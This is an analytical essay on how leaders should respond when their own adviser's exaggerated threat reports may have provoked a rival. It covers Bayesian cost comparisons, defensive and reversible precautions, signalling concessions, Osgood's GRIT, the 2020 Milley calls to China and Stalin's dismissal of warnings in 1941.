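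A government that foresees its rival's build-up can respond before it happens, so a test that looks for a delayed response will miss it. This problem is harder to deal with because better records do not help. According to a grant summary on Grantome, statistical tests had found surprisingly little evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union reacted to each other's arms. McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, found that the two countries' military spending and diplomatic hostility were consistent with each forecasting the other's behaviour.

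B cannot foresee which report a random run will produce, so the auditor can still learn from B's response, but only about how B reacts to surprises. If the adviser has exaggerated for years, B may have come to expect A's alarms and built a larger army in preparation. That army is induced tension, but B keeps it whether this month's report is red or amber, so comparing red and amber months will not reveal it.

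## What should leaders do while the source of the tension is unknown?

Hostility is just as dangerous when State A's own adviser provoked it. If State B's leaders expect an attack, they may strike first, as Israel did in 1967. A's leaders may therefore have to respond before they know where the tension came from.

### Which mistake costs more?

A's leaders can be firm with a frightened rival, which feeds a spiral, or restrained with an aggressor, which invites an attack. Suppose restraint towards an aggressor would cost A 100, firmness towards a frightened rival would cost 40, and the right choice in either case would cost nothing. If q is the chance that B is an aggressor, restraint has an expected cost of 100q and firmness has one of 40(1 − q). Firmness is the better choice when

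q > 40 / (40 + 100)

which is about 29 per cent. Leaders can therefore be right to stand firm even when they think B is probably not an aggressor.

The limit depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Perle's argument for arming when in doubt assumes that mistaken firmness does little harm beyond wasting money. If that harm were only 5, leaders should stand firm whenever q was above 5 per cent. If mistaken firmness could start a spiral that ended in a war as bad as the one they hoped to deter, the two mistakes would be equally harmful and the limit would be 50 per cent.

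An audit can change q, the probability that B is an aggressor, by showing that A's own actions may explain B's behaviour. Suppose A's leaders start with q at 20 per cent and believe that an aggressor would call up its reserves 90 per cent of the time, and a peaceful B 20 per cent of the time. A call-up then raises q to 53 per cent, and A should stand firm. But an auditor finds that the adviser's first report had no support and that A's tanks arrived before B did anything new. A peaceful B facing those tanks might call up its reserves 60 per cent of the time, so the call-up raises q to only 27 per cent. Restraint is now slightly better, with an expected loss of 27 against 29 for standing firm.

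Leaders can seldom wait for an inquiry to establish the source of the tension. The main British and American inquiries into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons reported more than a year after the invasion. Even while an inquiry is under way, A's leaders must either keep their tanks at the border or withdraw them.

### Precautions that suit both cases

A's leaders may have a third option that is tolerable whichever kind of rival they face. Suppose a set of precautions would mean a loss of 15 in either case.

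| A's policy | Cost if B is an aggressor | Cost if B is afraid | Best when q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 100 | 0 | Below 15% |
| Precautions | 15 | 15 | Between 15% and 62.5% |
| Firmness | 0 | 40 | Above 62.5% |

The precautions are the best choice at both 27 and 53 per cent, so A's leaders can begin them before they know what the auditor will find. The same precautions would also be appropriate if the rival were both greedy and insecure. Glaser notes that planning for such a rival can lead to the same policies as planning for uncertainty about which model applies.

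Defensive measures are the obvious options. A could build shelters for its aircraft or put obstacles across the roads an invader would use, neither of which would help it attack B. Glaser adds that a state that unilaterally adopts a purely defensive strategy gets most of the features of a cooperative policy without an agreement.

Reversible measures limit the damage if the alarm proves false. A can cancel its soldiers' leave and restore it a week later, but a new base creates jobs and contracts that people will defend. In 1983, Perroots advised watching the Soviet alert without answering it, which also left leaders free to respond later.

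A can also take steps that B will not notice and so will not react to, such as checking ammunition stocks or putting more analysts on the night shift. In the earlier example, a standing exaggeration of 10 induced 9.6 units of hostility in B. If A had hidden half of its reaction, the loop gain would have fallen from 0.49 to about 0.25, and the same exaggeration would have induced only 3.2 units. But hidden measures cannot deter anyone, and if B's spies discover them, B may mistake them for preparations for a surprise attack.

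### Explaining the deployment in private

A's leaders could also tell B privately that they moved their forces because of a report they now doubt. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's conflict trap depends on B not knowing about the mistake, so if B believed the explanation, that would remove one of the trap's causes.

But an aggressor could say the same thing. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) used a model of crisis bargaining to show that diplomatic statements can change a rival's beliefs about a state's intentions, even when the state gives up nothing by making them. Besides giving way or refusing, a state that feels threatened in the model can build arms, find new allies or strike first. A state that reveals hostile aims risks provoking these responses, which gives its rival a reason to take its threats seriously. The same reasoning gives less support to reassurances, since an aggressor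 would be glad if its target relaxed.

### How large should a concession be?

Kydd's answer to this problem is a concession that carries some risk. In later work he argued that two states that want only security can always find a concession that is safe enough for them to make but too risky for an aggressor, however little they trust each other at first.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the idea on 321 people, nearly all students. Some players earned most when they and their partner both cooperated, and others when they exploited a partner who cooperated. Players knew their own type but only the odds of their partner's. Each pair played two rounds, and the researchers varied the first round's stakes from a fifth of the second's to twice the second's.

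When the first-round stakes were lowest, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated were benign, so cooperation revealed little. At the highest stakes, nearly 85 per cent of those who cooperated were benign, but many benign players would not take the risk. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round after a first round with medium stakes, as Kydd's theory implies. For State A, moving the tanks a day's drive from the border could be about right, since sending one truck home would prove nothing and withdrawing every unit might be reckless.

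The experiment gives less support to the claim that initial trust does not matter. When each player had only a one in three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. An inflated alarm lowers A's trust in B, so it may weaken the best-known remedy. Governments do have advantages over the students in the experiment, who met a new partner in each game and could not talk to each other.

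### Concessions in small steps

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that rivals could reduce tension through a series of concessions, a method known as GRIT. One side announces that it wants to lower the tension, makes a small concession and invites the other to respond. If the other side responds, the next concession can be larger. If not, the first side tries a few more small ones, but keeps enough strength to retaliate if the other takes advantage.

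In the best-known example, President Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming American radio broadcasts. The two governments agreed that month to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

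By autumn the exchange had slowed. West Germany was objecting, and an American election year was approaching. Each side could still reverse every concession it had made, and both went on testing underground. The order of events fits Osgood's proposal, but the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly gone to war over Cuba eight months before the first concession and had been discussing a test ban since 1958. They might have reached an agreement without that concession.

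Laboratory games allow a fairer comparison. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other chooses. Each group or individual faced an opponent that followed one of four fixed strategies. Osgood's strategy won more cooperation than the other three, one of which was to copy the player's last move.

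A's leaders can also learn about B by making a concession. Suppose a frightened B would reciprocate a small withdrawal 60 per cent of the time and an aggressor would do so 20 per cent of the time, perhaps to deceive A. If q, the probability that B is an aggressor, starts at 27 per cent and B reciprocates, q falls to 11 per cent, which is low enough for restraint. If B does not reciprocate, q rises to 43 per cent, and A should keep its precautions. One failure to reciprocate is not enough to justify firmness, because a frightened government may also think the withdrawal is a trick.

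Some concessions are dangerous whatever their size. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* warns against giving a rival resources that would make its next conquest easier. A could safely pull back a tank battalion, for example, but not hand over the hill that controls the road to its capital. The paper also says that conceding a legitimate claim is safer than conceding an illegitimate one, because a rival that wins something it had no right to will expect to win more.

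### Reassuring China in 2020

In mid-October 2020, American defence officials saw intelligence that China feared a surprise American attack, according to *Mark Milley's crisis* by Axios. An Axios source attributed the fear to a mixture of conspiracy theories and bad Chinese intelligence. China is State A here because it was acting on the alarm, and the United States is State B.

The defence secretary, Mark Esper, had his staff send China a private message that the United States did not intend to attack. He also learned that a planned deployment to Asia had been moved up by a couple of weeks to allow for Covid quarantine, and he delayed the exercise until after the presidential election. The delay was a reversible way to avoid adding to the fear, but it could not have reassured China if China did not know about it.

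General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, then called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October and 8 January 2021. Milley described the calls under oath at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021). He said that Esper had directed the first call and China had requested the second, that eight people joined him for the first and eleven for the second, and that his message was "We are not going to attack you."

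The calls became notorious because a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa quoted Milley as promising to call Li before any attack. The Washington Examiner's *Milley under fire* (2021) reports that Milley told a House committee he would never tip off an enemy about a surprise attack and that the book had misconstrued the conversation.

Some senior officials also disputed the reason for the calls. John Ratcliffe, who had been director of national intelligence, said no intelligence had justified a call. The Washington Times (2021) reported that, according to two people who had worked with former secretary of state Mike Pompeo, he had never heard of any intelligence that China feared a surprise strike. The Washington Examiner's *Former Trump officials dispute Milley's version of events on China call* reports that Milley maintained the intelligence had been in the president's daily brief. Milley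 also testified that he had told Pompeo about the January call, but Pompeo could have known about the call without having seen the intelligence.

A Chinese statement supports part of Milley's account. On 29 October, the day before his first call, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said publicly that Esper had denied any intention of starting a military crisis. Breaking Defense's *One of the largest shifts in global geostrategic power* (2021) quotes the statement from a Pentagon report. So China had received the reassurance before Milley called, and he was repeating his government's message. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2021) records three calls between Milley and Li in 2020, which suggests that such contact was not unusual.

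It is much harder to show that the calls worked. A Chinese military source told the South China Morning Post, in *China feared US was trying to provoke a reaction*, that the first call had not settled Beijing's fears. Within weeks an American admiral visited Taiwan unannounced, and Taiwanese media reported that Pompeo and another senior official would follow. Chinese officers wondered whether some people in the Pentagon supported a plot to provoke a war. A private assurance does little to calm a rival who doubts that the speaker's colleagues agree. Axios could not establish whether anyone had told President Trump or the White House about the Pentagon's messages.

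American intelligence reported on 30 January that Chinese forces were lowering their readiness. By then, Milley had called again, the expected visits to Taiwan had not taken place, and Trump had left office. Any of these could have calmed China. The episode still shows that a government can try to correct a rival's false fear with little effort, through existing channels. State A could do the same for B, which now fears an attack that A does not intend.

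### After the alarm is withdrawn

A's leaders might be able to end the tension by switching the adviser off, provided A's forces go home as soon as the reports improve. In the earlier example, B's hostility would then fall from 19.6 to 14.7 after one round and 12.3 after two, and eventually return to 10.

Suppose the alarm has led A to build bases and sign contracts that add 5 units to its hostility regardless of later reports. B's hostility would settle at 16.9 instead of 10. Accurate reports would not reduce it further, because B really does face a stronger neighbour.

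Beliefs can also outlast the warning that produced them. In January 2023 the head of the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command told his officers he had a gut feeling that the United States would fight China in 2025, and ordered them to speed up their training. Later that year the command rehearsed moving thousands of airmen and hundreds of aircraft into the Pacific. In the Atlantic Council's *I was wrong about fighting China in 2025*, he withdraws the forecast but says he was right to sound the alarm and that the United States still isn't ready. He adds that China noticed the exercise. The failed forecast does not prove that the alarm was inflated, since the preparations might have helped to deter a war.

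B's politics may have changed too. Swaine (2022), writing for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that inflating the threat from China weakens moderates there. If B's moderates lost their posts during the crisis, its government will be less inclined to believe A's correction. Each country's public may also remember only what the other side did. The MIT handout suggests that schoolbooks and public debate often leave out the harm a country has done to others, so its people later see their neighbours' complaints as malice.

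To restore the old level of tension, A's leaders would therefore have to correct the adviser and also reverse the steps they took because of the alarm. They could make this easier by giving each emergency measure an end date when they approve it, so that extending it requires a new decision based on new evidence.

### What if the warning is true?

Leaders who know that an adviser can create the threat it reports may dismiss a correct warning. In 1941 Stalin received many warnings that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union. He suspected that Britain was trying to draw him into the war, and he did not want to provoke Hitler by mobilising. Germany attacked on 22 June, and the Soviet Union lost more than a thousand aircraft on the first day.

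But doubts about an adviser are not evidence that the rival is peaceful. Suppose q is 20 per cent before a warning, and the adviser warns about 90 per cent of aggressors. If it also warns about 10 per cent of peaceful rivals, a warning raises q to 69 per cent, and by the table above A should stand firm. If leaders suspect that it warns about 30 per cent of peaceful rivals, q rises only to 43 per cent, and they should take precautions. If they ignore the adviser completely, q stays at 20 per cent, which still justifies precautions. Stalin, for example, could have dispersed and hidden more of his aircraft without threatening Germany.

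This reply depends on having precautions that would work. If an aggressor could still inflict a loss of 60 on A despite the precautions, they would be the best choice only when q was between about 27 and 29 per cent. A's leaders would mostly be choosing between firmness and restraint, and if q was 20 per cent they would choose restraint. A small country next to a much stronger one may be in this position, and dismissing a true warning would be a serious danger for it. An aggressor would also have reason to encourage the idea that A's adviser was alarmist.

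A's leaders can reduce the danger by deciding in advance what would make them abandon restraint. A call-up of reservists is a poor test, because B needs them to defend itself as well as to attack. Bridging equipment and large fuel stocks close to the border would be a better test, because B would need them to advance but has much less use for them in defence. Someone other than the adviser should confirm that the equipment and fuel are there.
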